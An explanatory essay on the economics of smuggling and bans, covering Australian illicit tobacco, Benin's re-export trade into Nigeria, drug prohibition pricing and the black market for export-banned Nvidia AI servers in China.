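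In November 2026 the Australian government said the country's illicit tobacco market had shrunk for the first time in years, from 5,972 tonnes to between 4,453 and 5,893 (Head Topics, *Australia's Illicit Tobacco Market Shrinks After Years of Growth, Government Data Shows*). But 5,972 was the top of the previous year's range, which started at about 3,890. The low estimate therefore rose by about 15 per cent, while the high one barely moved. The market may have shrunk if the earlier high estimate was right, but the ranges overlap too much to tell.

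### Lower taxes or tougher enforcement

Advocates of tax cuts argue that a smaller price gap would reduce smuggling. British American Tobacco's Italian arm puts the illicit share at 2 per cent in Italy and 40 per cent in France and attributes the difference largely to tax and price, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Illicits Cost Italy €1B in Lost Revenue Over Five Years* (2026). The theory and the evidence on tariffs both support the direction of the effect, but Italy and France differ in much besides tax.

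Public-health researchers point to enforcement. Generation Vape's *Illicit tobacco use by Australian young adults in 2026* (2026) attributes much of the growth to weak laws on the sale and supply of tobacco. In Britain, ASH reports, consumption of illicit cigarettes has fallen almost 90 per cent since 2000 while prices more than tripled. Part of that fall reflects a decline in smoking, but it shows that a high price need not produce a large illegal market. After Michigan began to require tax stamps in 1998, smuggling responded much less to the tax rate, according to a study by Joel Slemrod that the Mackinac Center describes. In Queensland, legal cigarette sales rose 55 per cent after the state toughened its laws, according to The Queenslander's *Legal cigarette sales soar after black market crackdown* (2026). The federal excise had not been cut, so a lower tax cannot explain the increase.

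*Australia rejects far-right call to slash cigarette taxes by 75%* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government rejected the One Nation party's proposal to cut the excise by 75 per cent. The cut would lower the price of a A$50 pack to about A$25. Smugglers could still undercut that, since an importer with the costs above breaks even at A$4.50 a pack.

To keep revenue the same, legal sales would have to quadruple. The task force expected receipts of A$4 billion in 2025–26, which at current rates is the tax on about 1,700 tonnes. Smokers would therefore have to buy another 5,000 tonnes legally, which is 85 per cent of the highest new estimate of the illicit market and more than the lowest. If receipts fall to the A$2 billion that the task force projects for 2029–30, about half that increase would be enough. A deep tax cut would probably lose revenue now, but it would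 lose less the longer the legal market keeps shrinking. It would also make smoking cheaper for people who still buy legal cigarettes.

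## How did Benin come to live on trade smuggled into Nigeria?

North Carolina collected its own tax on cigarettes that bootleggers then took to states with higher taxes. Benin, on Nigeria's western border, has long taxed goods bound for Nigeria in the same way, on a scale that affects its whole economy. Nigeria has nearly twenty times as many people and produces almost forty times as much. It has protected its farms and factories with high tariffs and import bans, while Benin has taxed the same goods lightly.

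Benin traded in smuggled goods before it had a policy of doing so. During Nigeria's civil war in the late 1960s, traders sent Nigerian cocoa out through Benin, which became a major cocoa exporter without growing any. In 1973, when the first oil shock made Nigeria rich, Benin's government set out to profit from the boom. According to Stephen Golub and Ahmadou Aly Mbaye's *The Critical Role of Informal Trading with Nigeria* (2023), state banks lent money to re-exporters, and over the next two decades the government waived customs duties on rice and cloth and removed import quotas. John Igué and Soulé called the result an "entrepôt state" in a 1992 book.

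Frozen food shows how closely the trade followed Nigerian rules. Chicken and fish both need refrigeration, but in 2008 Nigeria banned imports of frozen chicken and charged only a modest tariff on fish. Golub (2012) reports in *Entrepôt Trade and Smuggling in West Africa* that Benin imported chicken worth 58.6 billion CFA francs that year and fish worth 5.3 billion. Togo, which has no border with Nigeria, imported less chicken than fish.

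### A bag of rice from port to market

In 2013 Nigeria charged 110 per cent on imported rice, and the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay calculated how this affected the cost of a 50-kilo bag from Thailand, which was about 4,800 naira on the world market. The table compares the legal route through Lagos with two routes through Cotonou, Benin's main port. The last row is a calculation that applies Golub's figure of 0.85 per cent for goods in transit to a landlocked country and assumes the same cost of crossing the border.

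| Route | World price | Duty and taxes | Cost of crossing, including bribes | Cost in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally through Lagos | 4,800 | 5,280 (110%) | none | 10,080 |
| Cotonou, declared for use in Benin | 4,800 | 1,680 (35%) | 520 | 7,000 |
| Cotonou, declared in transit to Niger | 4,800 | 41 (0.85%) | 520 | 5,361 |

A bag of smuggled rice usually sold for about 9,000 naira. On the middle route, Nigeria's treasury missed out on 5,280 naira per bag. Of that, Benin's treasury took 1,680, the people who got the bag over the border took 520, the smuggler kept 2,000, and the buyer saved 1,080 compared with a legal bag. At these prices a smuggler could lose 22 per cent of the bags to seizures and still break even, or 40 per cent with transit papers.

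Golub could not fully explain why anyone paid the higher Beninese duty when transit status was so cheap, though transit papers presumably have costs of their own. But importers did respond to the difference in tax. When Benin cut its taxes on rice for domestic use from 33 to 14 per cent in 2014, the share of rice that importers declared as transit or re-exports fell from about half to about a quarter.

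### How large the trade is

Mirror statistics miss most of this trade, because neither country's customs records the goods crossing into Nigeria. Nigeria accounted for only about 6 per cent of Benin's official exports in 2015–2017.

Golub and Mbaye therefore look for imports larger than Benin could have used itself. In 2012–2014 the country imported about 80 dollars' worth of cars per person each year, eight times the West African average. Almost all its imported rice was parboiled, which Nigerians prefer and the Beninese do not. In 2014 importers declared 326,000 cars as in transit to Niger, where people almost certainly buy fewer than 10,000 a year.

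When the trade peaked in 2011–2014, Benin imported about 4 billion dollars a year of nine products that Nigeria protected. These imports equalled half of Benin's GDP, and about 80 per cent of them probably went to Nigeria. Most of their value goes to foreign producers, so Golub and Mbaye estimate how much Benin keeps. They assume that goods for Nigeria are worth 50 per cent of GDP, and that Benin keeps 70 per cent of the value of cars, 50 per cent of goods falsely declared for domestic use and 20 per cent of everything else. Under these assumptions, if the three groups make up 20, 20 and 60 per cent of the trade, Benin's income from it is 18 per cent of GDP. If the trade halves, the same calculation gives 9 per cent.

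The revenue figures are more reliable because they start from customs receipts. Transit and re-exports supplied 41 per cent of import tax revenue in 2012–2015. Adding goods that importers declared for domestic use but sent to Nigeria raises the share to about half. Import taxes were about half of Benin's tax revenue, so roughly a quarter of all its tax revenue came from goods on their way to Nigeria.

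Estimates of employment vary much more. A 2002 study put direct jobs in used cars at 15,000 and indirect jobs at about 100,000, but in 2009 Golub estimated only several thousand indirect jobs. A 2011 government survey interviewed traders at unofficial crossings for ten days, but only in daylight, and the largest traders usually cross at night. Benin's statistics office, INStaD, ran a new survey in four rounds in 2022 and 2023 because it lacked up-to-date figures.

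The trade rises and falls with Nigerian incomes, which depend on oil. When the oil price collapsed in 2015–2017, Benin's imports of the nine products fell by about half. Nigeria kept the official value of the naira high, but the black-market price of a dollar rose from under 200 naira at the end of 2014 to about 500 in February 2017. Smugglers mostly buy their dollars on that market, so cars and cloth became far more expensive for Nigerians. By 2017 transit and re-exports supplied only 11 per cent of Benin's import taxes.

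The rice trade recovered by 2017, which Golub and Mbaye attribute to rice being a necessity. Another possible reason is that Nigeria's central bank stopped selling cheap official dollars to rice importers in June 2015, so they lost an advantage over smugglers. BusinessDay separately reported that Benin's imports of Thai rice soared after that decision. But Nigeria also shut cloth importers out of the official dollar market, and the cloth trade still collapsed, so the currency rule cannot fully explain the recovery in rice.

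### Petrol in the other direction

Nigeria sold petrol at home for far less than the world price, which Benin's price roughly followed. From 1991 to 2016 a litre cost on average 22 US cents more in Benin. Someone who carried 100 litres across the border could gain about 22 dollars, less the cost of the trip and any discount to buyers. Smugglers used canoes, scooters and cars with enlarged tanks, or went on foot. Smuggled petrol supplied about 10 per cent of Benin's consumption in 1999, 83 per cent in 2001 and still about 80 per cent in 2013.

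As legal filling stations near the border closed, buying smuggled petrol became the easiest option even for people who did not care about the price. *Étudier l'État à partir de l'informalité* (Eyebiyi, 2016) describes the trade as a source of work for thousands of unemployed people. Estimates from the early 2000s put the number of workers at 20,000 to 40,000. Benin lost fuel taxes worth about 1 per cent of GDP but gained about as much by getting petrol below the world price, at the expense of the Nigerian treasury.

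### Why Benin does not police the border

On the middle route in the table, Benin's treasury earns 1,680 naira from each bag that gets through. If Benin stopped the smugglers, it would pay for the patrols and lose the duty, while the benefit would go to Nigerian growers and the Nigerian treasury. Benin would also lose this income if Nigeria abolished its tariffs. *Smuggling against Industrialisation* (2025), a paper published by SOAS in London, argues more broadly that border communities, traders and several West African states depend on trade barriers for their profits.

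Nigeria loses about three times as much duty on each bag as Benin collects, so in principle it could pay Benin to enforce the border and still gain money. That holds only if at least a third of the smuggled bags would otherwise enter legally, and Nigeria would have to trust Benin to enforce the border. The two countries' presidents promised in 2003 to curb smuggling, with no lasting effect. In 2013 a Nigerian customs official accused Benin's government of complicity in smuggling cars, according to the trade law centre tralac.

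Competition from Togo limits what Benin can charge. In 2003 Benin raised its effective tax on cars in transit from about 3 to 11 per cent. Its transit and re-export trade fell from 63 to 25 per cent of GDP, while Togo's rose from 51 to 88 per cent. A border dispute with Nigeria that year also contributed to the shift. When Benin doubled the tax on cars in 2012, trade again shifted towards Togo. If Benin closed the route altogether, some of the goods would probably reach Nigeria through Togo and Niger instead.

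### Why crossing is cheap

The border is about 800 kilometres long and has far more unofficial crossings than customs posts. Traders use dirt tracks and canals, and they dig a new canal when officers patrol an existing one. Sahara Reporters (2023) followed smugglers on one track, where a guide estimated that 300 motorcycles a day each carried six to eight bags of rice. If each motorcycle made one loaded trip a day, the track carried about 105 tonnes a day, or 38,000 tonnes a year. India shipped about 1.57 million tonnes of non-basmati rice to Benin in 2025, which about forty such tracks could carry.

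Smugglers also need partners they can trust, because no court will enforce an illegal contract. The colonial border split both the Yoruba in the south and the Hausa in the north, so traders on either side share languages, religion and relatives. They lend to each other and settle debts without written contracts, which saves the cost of guarding against cheats. In the rice example, the whole crossing, including bribes, cost only 8 per cent of the bag's price in Benin.

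### The closure of 2019–2020

Nigeria had closed this border before, from 1984 to 1986, to stop petrol leaving. It also shut every filling station within 10 kilometres of Benin. Golub and Mbaye cite research by the political scientist John Heilbrunn, who found that the effects were short-lived at best and that Nigeria's 1985 recession reduced smuggling far more.

The next long closure mainly targeted rice. *Did border closure cause food inflation in Nigeria?* (Bello, 2022) reports that the government partly closed the land borders in August 2019, halted all trade across them in October, though people could still cross, and kept the policy in place until December 2020. Supporters said the closure cut imports of rice and poultry and protected farmers.

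Kwarkye (2021), in *Nigeria's border closures haven't served their purpose*, and others reported that smuggling continued despite the border closure. Nnabuihe (2026), in *Nigeria's Border Closure Failed to Stop Smuggling. Here's Why*, draws on interviews, archives and newspapers to argue that the closure reorganised smuggling networks. Illegal routes multiplied, and traders made more informal deals with officials at checkpoints. This is good evidence of displacement, but interviews cannot establish how many tonnes got through.

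Prices suggest that the closure made smuggling more expensive. Annual food inflation in Nigeria rose from about 13 per cent in August 2019 to nearly 15 per cent in December. It would probably have risen less if as much rice had arrived as cheaply as before, although other costs were rising too. From March 2020 the pandemic makes the figures impossible to interpret. Benin's official GDP grew by nearly 4 per cent in 2020, which would have been very unlikely if a trade worth even a tenth of GDP had stopped, unless the official figures miss most of that trade.

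When the border reopened, the bans on rice and poultry stayed in force. PRNigeria (2021) reported that the illegal rice trade was booming.

### Narrowing the gap

President Bola Tinubu ended the petrol subsidy in May 2023, and the pump price roughly tripled within two months. Nigeria's petroleum regulator soon reported that the country was using over a quarter less petrol a day. Some of the fall came from Nigerians driving less, so it doesn't show how much smuggling fell, but the higher price removed much of the profit in carrying petrol to Benin without extra border patrols. The price gap between the two countries may have partly reopened later. The naira fell sharply after the government unified its exchange rates in June, and a weaker naira makes Nigerian petrol cheaper for people who pay in CFA francs unless the pump price rises to match.

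Rice was still profitable to smuggle. In May 2025 a tonne of parboiled rice delivered to Cotonou cost 418 dollars, or about 21 dollars a bag, according to S&P Global's *West African parboiled rice prices hit record lows amid oversupply, low demand* (2025). A bag that had come through Benin sold in Nigeria for 54,000 naira, about 34 dollars, while a bag of Nigerian rice cost 62,000 naira.

In April 2026 Nigeria cut its duty on rice from 70 to 47.5 per cent, and on broken rice to 30 per cent. A bag of rice then cost about 20.70 dollars in West African ports. If Benin still taxed rice at 14 per cent, the duty saved by smuggling a bag through Cotonou fell from about 11.60 dollars to 6.90. A trader in Cotonou quoted in S&P Global's *Nigeria's rice tariff slash sparks concerns over prices, Benin trade routes* (2026) thought Benin would still be cheaper, unless importers in Nigeria falsely declared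 their cargo as broken rice. False declarations would cut the saving to about 3.30 dollars a bag and move some of the evasion from the land border to Nigerian ports.

Even if Nigeria and Benin charged equal duties, the trade through Cotonou might continue. In 2018, border checks and paperwork for an import took 408 hours in Nigeria and 141 in Benin, according to World Bank figures in Brookings' *The effects of Nigeria's closed borders on informal trade with Benin*.

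Lowering barriers also hurts some people. Ending the subsidy raised the price of petrol for every Nigerian driver, and rice millers told S&P Global that the tariff cut threatened local growers. Closing the border hurts people who break no law, since it also blocks legal trade.

Benin's newest rule does not look like an attempt to stop the rice trade. Since April 2026 rice importers have needed an annual licence and a deposit of 1 billion CFA francs (about 1.7 million dollars), according to S&P Global's *Benin's new rice import rules may disrupt Cotonou shipments* (2026). They must also each commit to importing at least 50,000 tonnes a month. Three importers at that minimum would bring in more rice in a year than India shipped to Benin in 2025, and India's shipments came to over 100 kilos for every person in the country.

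The two customs services have agreed to share satellite data on smuggling routes, according to Benin Web TV's *Fighting cross-border fraud*. But in September 2026 the head of Nigerian customs said that officers at the joint border post at Sèmè-Kraké still had no common system for exchanging declarations or cargo lists, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria, Benin Integrate Customs Systems to Cut Border Delays* (2026). Most smugglers avoid the post, so shared records would be more useful against false transit papers, because Nigerian officers could see how many cars and how much parboiled rice had landed in Cotonou.

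### Whether the trade fed Benin or trapped it

Igué, who helped coin the term "entrepôt state", describes both benefits and harms of the trade for Benin in *Discussion of 'The Critical Role of Informal Trading with Nigeria'* (2023). Cheap Nigerian petrol, drinks and building materials leave Beninese families with more money to spend. But Nigerian cement sold along the border for 50,000 CFA francs a tonne when Beninese cement cost 65,000, and Igué expected Benin's cement factories to close.

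Golub and Mbaye lean towards the view that the trade trapped Benin, because it draws able people into smuggling, gives officials a stake in corruption and leaves the government with less reason to promote other industries. They suggest Benin could follow Hong Kong, which turned to manufacturing after the United Nations embargo on China in 1951 cut into its entrepôt trade. They concede that smuggling need not hold back farming or industry, because Benin has plenty of underemployed people who would gladly take better jobs. If so, the main obstacle is bad conditions for legal business, and suppressing the trade would take away many people's income without creating jobs to replace it.

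The slump of 2015–2017 is the best evidence on the question. Tax revenue fell from 14.5 to 12.6 per cent of GDP, mostly because goods bound for Nigeria brought in less, and businesses around the car parks of Cotonou closed. This confirms that Benin was dangerously exposed to decisions and shocks in Nigeria. The slump is much weaker evidence that the trade had kept other industries from growing, since two years is too short for new ones to appear.

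## How far can a ban raise prices and contain a trade?

Nigeria banned imports of frozen chicken, but traders still brought it in through Benin. A ban leaves no legal imports for smugglers to undercut, so the price depends on what it costs to supply the good illegally. The best evidence comes from drugs, which governments have banned for decades and spent heavily to suppress.

### Risks and prices

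In their 1986 essay *Risks and Prices*, Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that dealers pass the costs of enforcement on to users. These costs include the drugs that police seize and the pay dealers want for risking prison or violence from other criminals. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) compare this pay for risk with the higher wages of miners and deep-sea divers.

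Let *c* now stand for the full cost of supplying one unit, in money, and *F* for the penalty on each unit officers catch. For a prison term, *F* is the sum a seller would accept to serve it. If competition removes any profit on average, the earlier break-even formula, rewritten for a price instead of a price gap, becomes

*p* = (*c* + *πF*) / (1 − *π*)

With *c* at 10, *F* at 50 and *π* at 0.2, the price is 25. If officers catch twice the share, *π* rises to 0.4 and the price rises to 50.

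The effect on consumption depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases for each 1 per cent change in price. At an elasticity of −0.5, doubling the price from 25 to 50 cuts purchases by 29 per cent and raises spending by 41 per cent. The table assumes that people would buy 100 units at the legal price of 10.

| | Price | Units bought | Total spending | Cost of goods that arrive | Cost of seized goods | Cost of penalties |
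|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trade | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban, 20% caught | 25 | 63 | 1,581 | 632 | 158 | 791 |
| Ban, 40% caught | 50 | 45 | 2,236 | 447 | 298 | 1,491 |

Sellers make no net gain on average once the risk of prison is counted, but those who avoid prison do very well. Caulkins and Reuter imagine dealers who face a 50 per cent chance of a prison term that they would want 500,000 dollars to serve. Competition then adds 250,000 dollars to each dealer's income. Dealers who stay free keep all of it, while those who go to prison have received only half of what they would have wanted for the term.

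### What a ban costs

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) uses the same formula and adds what sellers spend on avoiding detection, including the cost of working without courts to enforce contracts. Since sellers make no profit on average, buyers' total spending equals sellers' total costs. If demand is inelastic, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, stricter enforcement makes the trade use more resources even as it shrinks.

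In the table, the milder ban stops people from buying 37 units, which they would have valued at 581 in total. The illegal trade also uses up 581 more in resources than the legal trade did. The ban therefore costs 1,162, or about 32 for each unit it prevents, not counting the cost of the police. It is worthwhile only if each of those units would have done more than 32 of harm to other people, which is over three times the legal price.

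A first small reduction in consumption is worthwhile only if the harm to others per unit exceeds the price divided by the elasticity of demand (ignoring its minus sign). At an elasticity of −0.5, this threshold is twice the price. Becker and colleagues conclude that a war on drugs makes sense only if drug use does more than twice as much harm to others as it is worth to users.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that penalties are a real cost, which is roughly right for prison but wrong for fines. The second is the elasticity of demand, for which Becker and colleagues say there are no reliable estimates, although studies cluster around −0.5. Demand for addictive goods may respond much more to price over time. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study of opium in Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 that estimated the elasticity at −0.48 in the short run and −1.38 in the long run. At −1.38,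 doubling the price cuts purchases by 62 per cent and spending by 23 per cent, and the threshold for harm drops to about 0.7 times the price.

Becker and colleagues argue that a tax would do better than a ban. A tax of 15 on legal sales would also raise the price to 25 and cut purchases to 63 units, but the treasury would collect the 949 that goes to seized goods and penalties under the ban. The government would threaten untaxed sellers with the same penalties, but would have few of them to catch, because legal sellers could match their prices.

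The argument assumes that making a drug legal would not in itself attract many new users, and Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on this is unclear. It also assumes that the government keeps enforcing the law against untaxed sellers. Australia taxed cigarettes heavily without effective enforcement, and smugglers took at least half of the market.

### From the farm to the street

Caulkins and Reuter report what a kilogram of cocaine cost at each stage on its way to American users, adjusted for purity.

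| Stage | Price per pure kilogram | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Farm in Colombia | $800 | 100% |
| Export from Colombia | $2,400 | 91% |
| Wholesale in Los Angeles, by the kilogram | $19,000 | 76% |
| Wholesale, by the ounce | $27,000 | 73% |
| Street | $122,000 | 64% |

The price of cocaine rises about 150-fold, and more than three quarters of the final price is added after the ounce dealer buys. Transport explains almost none of the increase. A courier company would carry a legal kilogram from Bogotá to Miami for less than 50 dollars, while smuggling a kilogram of cocaine adds about 13,500 dollars to its price.

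An earlier estimate by Caulkins and Reuter breaks down the 1990 street price by cost. Compensation for violence made up 33 per cent, compensation for the risk of prison 24 per cent, labour about 16 per cent, importing 12 per cent, seizures 8 to 11 per cent, and the price in Colombia 1 per cent. The share for violence is the least certain, because it comes from Washington, D.C., in the late 1980s, when the trade was unusually violent.

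Street dealers add the most to the price because they spread their risk over very few grams. Suppose a smuggler wants 5 million dollars a year and moves 500 kilograms, while a street dealer wants 50,000 dollars and sells half a kilogram. The smuggler's pay adds 10 dollars to each gram and the dealer's adds 100.

It is less clear how much border enforcement affects the street price. If heroin costs 50,000 dollars a kilogram on arrival and 500,000 on the street, a 50 per cent rise in the import price adds 25,000 dollars to dealers' costs. If they pass on only that sum, the street price rises by 5 per cent. But some costs, such as theft by employees, grow with the value of the drugs, and if all of them did, the street price would rise by 50 per cent. In the 1980s, the import and street prices of cocaine did move in proportion, but both were falling for most of that period, and the same outside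 causes may have lowered both.

### Why prices fell as prisons filled

By the late 2000s American prisons and jails held about 500,000 people for drug offences. Caulkins and Reuter think a cocaine seller's risk of prison was plausibly more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. The formula predicts that a higher risk of prison raises the price if nothing else changes.

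In the early 1980s the market may have grown faster than enforcement. If sales grow tenfold and police resources fivefold, the risk on each kilogram halves. Market growth cannot explain the later years, since the estimated number of chronic cocaine and heroin users fell by a third between 1988 and 2000. Dealers may also have needed less compensation for the risk of violence as the trade aged and became less violent. Many people leaving prison could not find legal work and went back to dealing, which made it easier to replace arrested dealers.

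Some evidence suggests that tougher enforcement held prices up. Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated in 2004 that cocaine prices would have fallen further without it. Mark-ups are also generally steeper in the United States than in Britain, where enforcement is less severe. In estimates collected by Caulkins and Reuter, making a cocaine purchase a thousand times smaller multiplies the price per gram by about 2.5 in Britain and by 3 to 7 in the United States. The countries differ in other ways too, so this comparison offers only modest support.

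Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices, though they warn that the studies are few and flawed. They accept that a ban itself raises prices far above legal levels. Caulkins and Reuter think the United States could halve its number of drug prisoners with only modest effects on drug use. Aziani (2026) credits Reuter's work with showing that lighter enforcement can achieve many of a ban's intended benefits, but this is an admiring summary of the same research, not a separate test.

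### Shortages that lasted

Enforcement has sometimes raised prices sharply for a while.

| Market | Price per pure gram before | Price during the shortage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, United States, 1989–90 | $190 | $235 | 24% |
| Methamphetamine, United States, 1994–95 | $160 | $254 | 59% |
| Methamphetamine, United States, 1997–98 | $178 | $256 | 44% |
| Heroin, Australia, 2000–01 | $750 | $2,250 | 200% |

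These are yearly averages, which hide the peaks. Cocaine prices rose by 50 to 100 per cent at the worst point of a shortage that lasted about 18 months, during the Colombian government's fight with the Medellín traffickers. Methamphetamine became scarce after restrictions on the chemicals used to make it. Most markets recover within a year or two, but Australian heroin still cost twice its old price in 2003. Overdoses in Australia fell by as much as 80 per cent within three months.

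The cause of the Australian shortage is disputed. Police seized 126 kilograms of heroin from one smuggling organisation in Bangkok in January 2000 and about 100 kilograms in Vancouver in September, but neither seizure had a clear effect on the market. The Vancouver case led them to a front company in Fiji, which they shut down in October. They seized another 357 kilograms and, by the Australian police's account, ended a sophisticated method of concealment. If the Fiji operation caused the shortage, the loss of people and methods mattered more than the loss of heroin, which traffickers can replace at wholesale prices.

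Arresting street dealers rarely creates a drug shortage because there are too many dealers. An American city of a million people has about 3,300 cocaine sellers, and a large police operation arrests a few hundred. Caulkins and Reuter expect enforcement to work better while a market is small, because the same number of officers puts each seller at greater risk and buyers struggle to find sellers. Methamphetamine was popular on the West Coast years before it spread to Missouri, and enforcement may have caused the delay. They concede that there is almost no direct evidence for this effect, since nobody can observe the market that would have formed without enforcement.

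### Moving the route

Traffickers also recover by changing routes. After the authorities sprayed Mexican marijuana with the herbicide paraquat in the late 1970s, Colombia quickly replaced Mexico as the main supplier to the United States. Miami was a principal port of entry for cocaine in 1980, but by 1990 the south-western border had replaced it.

Melissa Dell's 2015 paper *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* examined this kind of displacement by comparing Mexican towns where the PAN, the party leading the crackdown on traffickers, narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. Drug violence rose after the narrow wins, and traffic shifted to other roads, where violence also rose. Towns on either side of a close election should otherwise be similar, so the comparison is strong evidence that the crackdowns caused the shift.

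Seizures can also do harm further along the route. Juan Camilo Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo found that when Colombia seized more cocaine, drug violence in Mexico increased. Their explanation depends on inelastic demand, which means that scarcity raises the total value of the trade and gives traffickers more to fight over.

### Do bans favour potent goods?

A common claim is that bans push a trade towards compact, potent goods, because these are easier to hide. Suppose beer with 5 per cent alcohol costs 1 dollar a litre and spirits with 40 per cent cost 8 dollars, so that a litre of pure alcohol costs 20 dollars either way. If smuggling adds 4 dollars to each litre of drink, a litre of pure alcohol costs 100 dollars as beer and 30 dollars as spirits. Buyers who mainly want the alcohol will switch to spirits. The effect disappears if the risk and the penalty rise in proportion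 to potency.

The logic is sound, but the evidence in the drug literature is thin. Caulkins and Reuter mention that Kleiman wondered whether successful action against marijuana, which is bulky, had led smugglers to switch to cocaine. Cocaine also travels in concentrated form, and dealers dilute it before it reaches the street, as the purity figures show. But marijuana remains by far the most widely used illegal drug in the United States. Its sellers can expect at least 40 years of selling for each year in prison, so they have less reason to abandon a bulky product.

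### AI chips in China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China. The B300 server, which contains eight chips, is one of the most valuable banned products. Its price in China shows how a premium can change as enforcement tightens.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | 14% |
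| April 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 82% |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | A fifth to a sixth of that | 400–500% |

The first two rows come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report based on industry sources, with the 2025 price converted at the April exchange rate. The last row comes from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, and gives the highest asking price, so typical sale prices may be much lower. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* puts the American price lower, at about 400,000 dollars, which would make every premium larger.

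A smuggler who paid the American price and risked losing only the server could have lost about 12 per cent of shipments in late 2025, or 45 per cent in April 2026, and still broken even. At the November asking price, the break-even loss rate would be at least 80 per cent. The small premium in 2025 suggests that smuggling was then cheap and fairly safe, as it often is when goods pass through customs with false papers.

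Prosecutors describe that method in the case of Greg Lui, a Californian charged in autumn 2026 with smuggling more than 300 million dollars' worth of servers in 2023 and 2024. He allegedly told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports needed no licence, and then had freight companies send the servers on to China (*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). One order covered 27 servers for 7.6 million dollars. At that price, 300 million would buy about 1,070 servers.

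Other cases suggest a larger trade. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and he pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of B300 chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If the charges are true, these cases set a rough lower limit on the trade, because prosecutions cover only the smugglers whom officers found.

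The sources in the Reuters report linked the price rise in early 2026 to the Super Micro case, which frightened off suppliers. But Chinese demand for computing power was also growing fast, and shipments of the H200 chip, which both governments had approved for sale, had stalled over conditions. We can't tell from the price alone how much each of these contributed, or whether fewer servers were getting through.

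The shortage then spread to weaker hardware. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 chip tripled in price to as much as $82,000 and that buyers adapted gaming cards. Buyers moved to less potent goods because the most powerful chips had become so scarce, whereas the claim about bans predicts a move to more potent ones.

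In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At the same time, it restricted a legal substitute for smuggling. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had been renting time on restricted chips in foreign data centres.

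Both changes should raise the premium, the first by making smuggling harder and the second by sending some renters to the black market. Ferreira's figure of 3.4 million dollars appeared a week after the rule took effect, which is too soon to credit the rule with the whole increase, especially since the Chinese price had already doubled by the spring.

### When a trade counts as contained

A ban contains a trade to the extent that it reduces how much of the good arrives, even if the remaining trade is open and highly profitable. Ferreira writes that a buyer in Shenzhen can find a banned chip just by asking the right person. But a Chinese company with 34 million dollars could buy only 10 servers at the November asking price, compared with 50 to 60 at the American price.

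Whether that is enough depends on the harm the ban is meant to prevent. Caulkins and Reuter distinguish harms that come from drug use, such as overdoses, from harms that come from spending on drugs, such as theft by users and corruption. In the example with 40 per cent of sellers caught, harm from use falls by more than half, while harm from spending more than doubles. For chips, the American government mainly wants to limit computing power in China, so the number of servers matters more than the smugglers' income. But that income also pays for more smuggling. A smuggler who can make more than 2.5 million dollars on one server can offer a customs officer a very large bribe to let it through.

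## When do border officials become the weak point?

In the break-even formula, an authority sets the detection probability by hiring officers and buying boats. But that probability also depends on whether an officer who finds smuggled goods reports them, and an importer can pay the officer not to.

### The bribe as a bargain

Suppose an importer owes a duty of 100 and an official could let the cargo through without collecting it. If they make a deal, the importer faces an expected penalty of 10, and the official faces an expected loss of 15, mainly from the risk of dismissal. The importer will pay at most 90 and the official will accept anything above 15, which leaves a surplus of 75 to share. If they split it equally, the bribe is 52.5 and the importer saves 37.5 after the expected penalty.

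If the duty and the importer's penalty are both ten times higher, the bribe rises to 457.5. The official's expected loss stays at 15, because a dismissed official loses the same job whatever the cargo was worth.

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed paying enforcers more and monitoring them, so that honesty becomes the better choice. Suppose the authority discovers one corrupt deal in twenty and dismisses the official. The official then faces an expected loss of 15 if the job is worth 300 more, over the rest of a career, than the next best job. To prevent every deal, this premium has to be large enough that the expected loss equals the most the importer would pay.

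| Duty on the cargo | Most the importer would pay | Bribe | Job premium that prevents the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 52.5 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 457.5 | 18,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,507.5 | 180,000 |

The wage premium needed to keep officials honest grows with the value of the cargo they inspect, so a wage that is enough at a quiet land crossing may be far too low at a container port. Becker and Stigler suggested that the state can recover the cost of the premium by charging officials a fee when they take the job. But few recruits could afford a fee that covered the premium needed for the most valuable cargo they would inspect.

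Becker and Stigler's other method was to give enforcers a share of the compensation they help victims to claim. Customs services do something similar when they give inspectors part of the fines they impose. Suppose an inspector finds hidden goods, and the importer owes the duty of 100 and a fine of 100. If the inspector gets a fifth of the fine, reporting the goods earns him 20. The importer would pay up to 190 to keep them secret, and the inspector would accept anything above 35, so they settle on a bribe of 112.5. The reward would have to reach 175 to prevent the deal, which is most of the 200 the state would collect. Inspectors who could earn that much from an accusation might start accusing honest importers.

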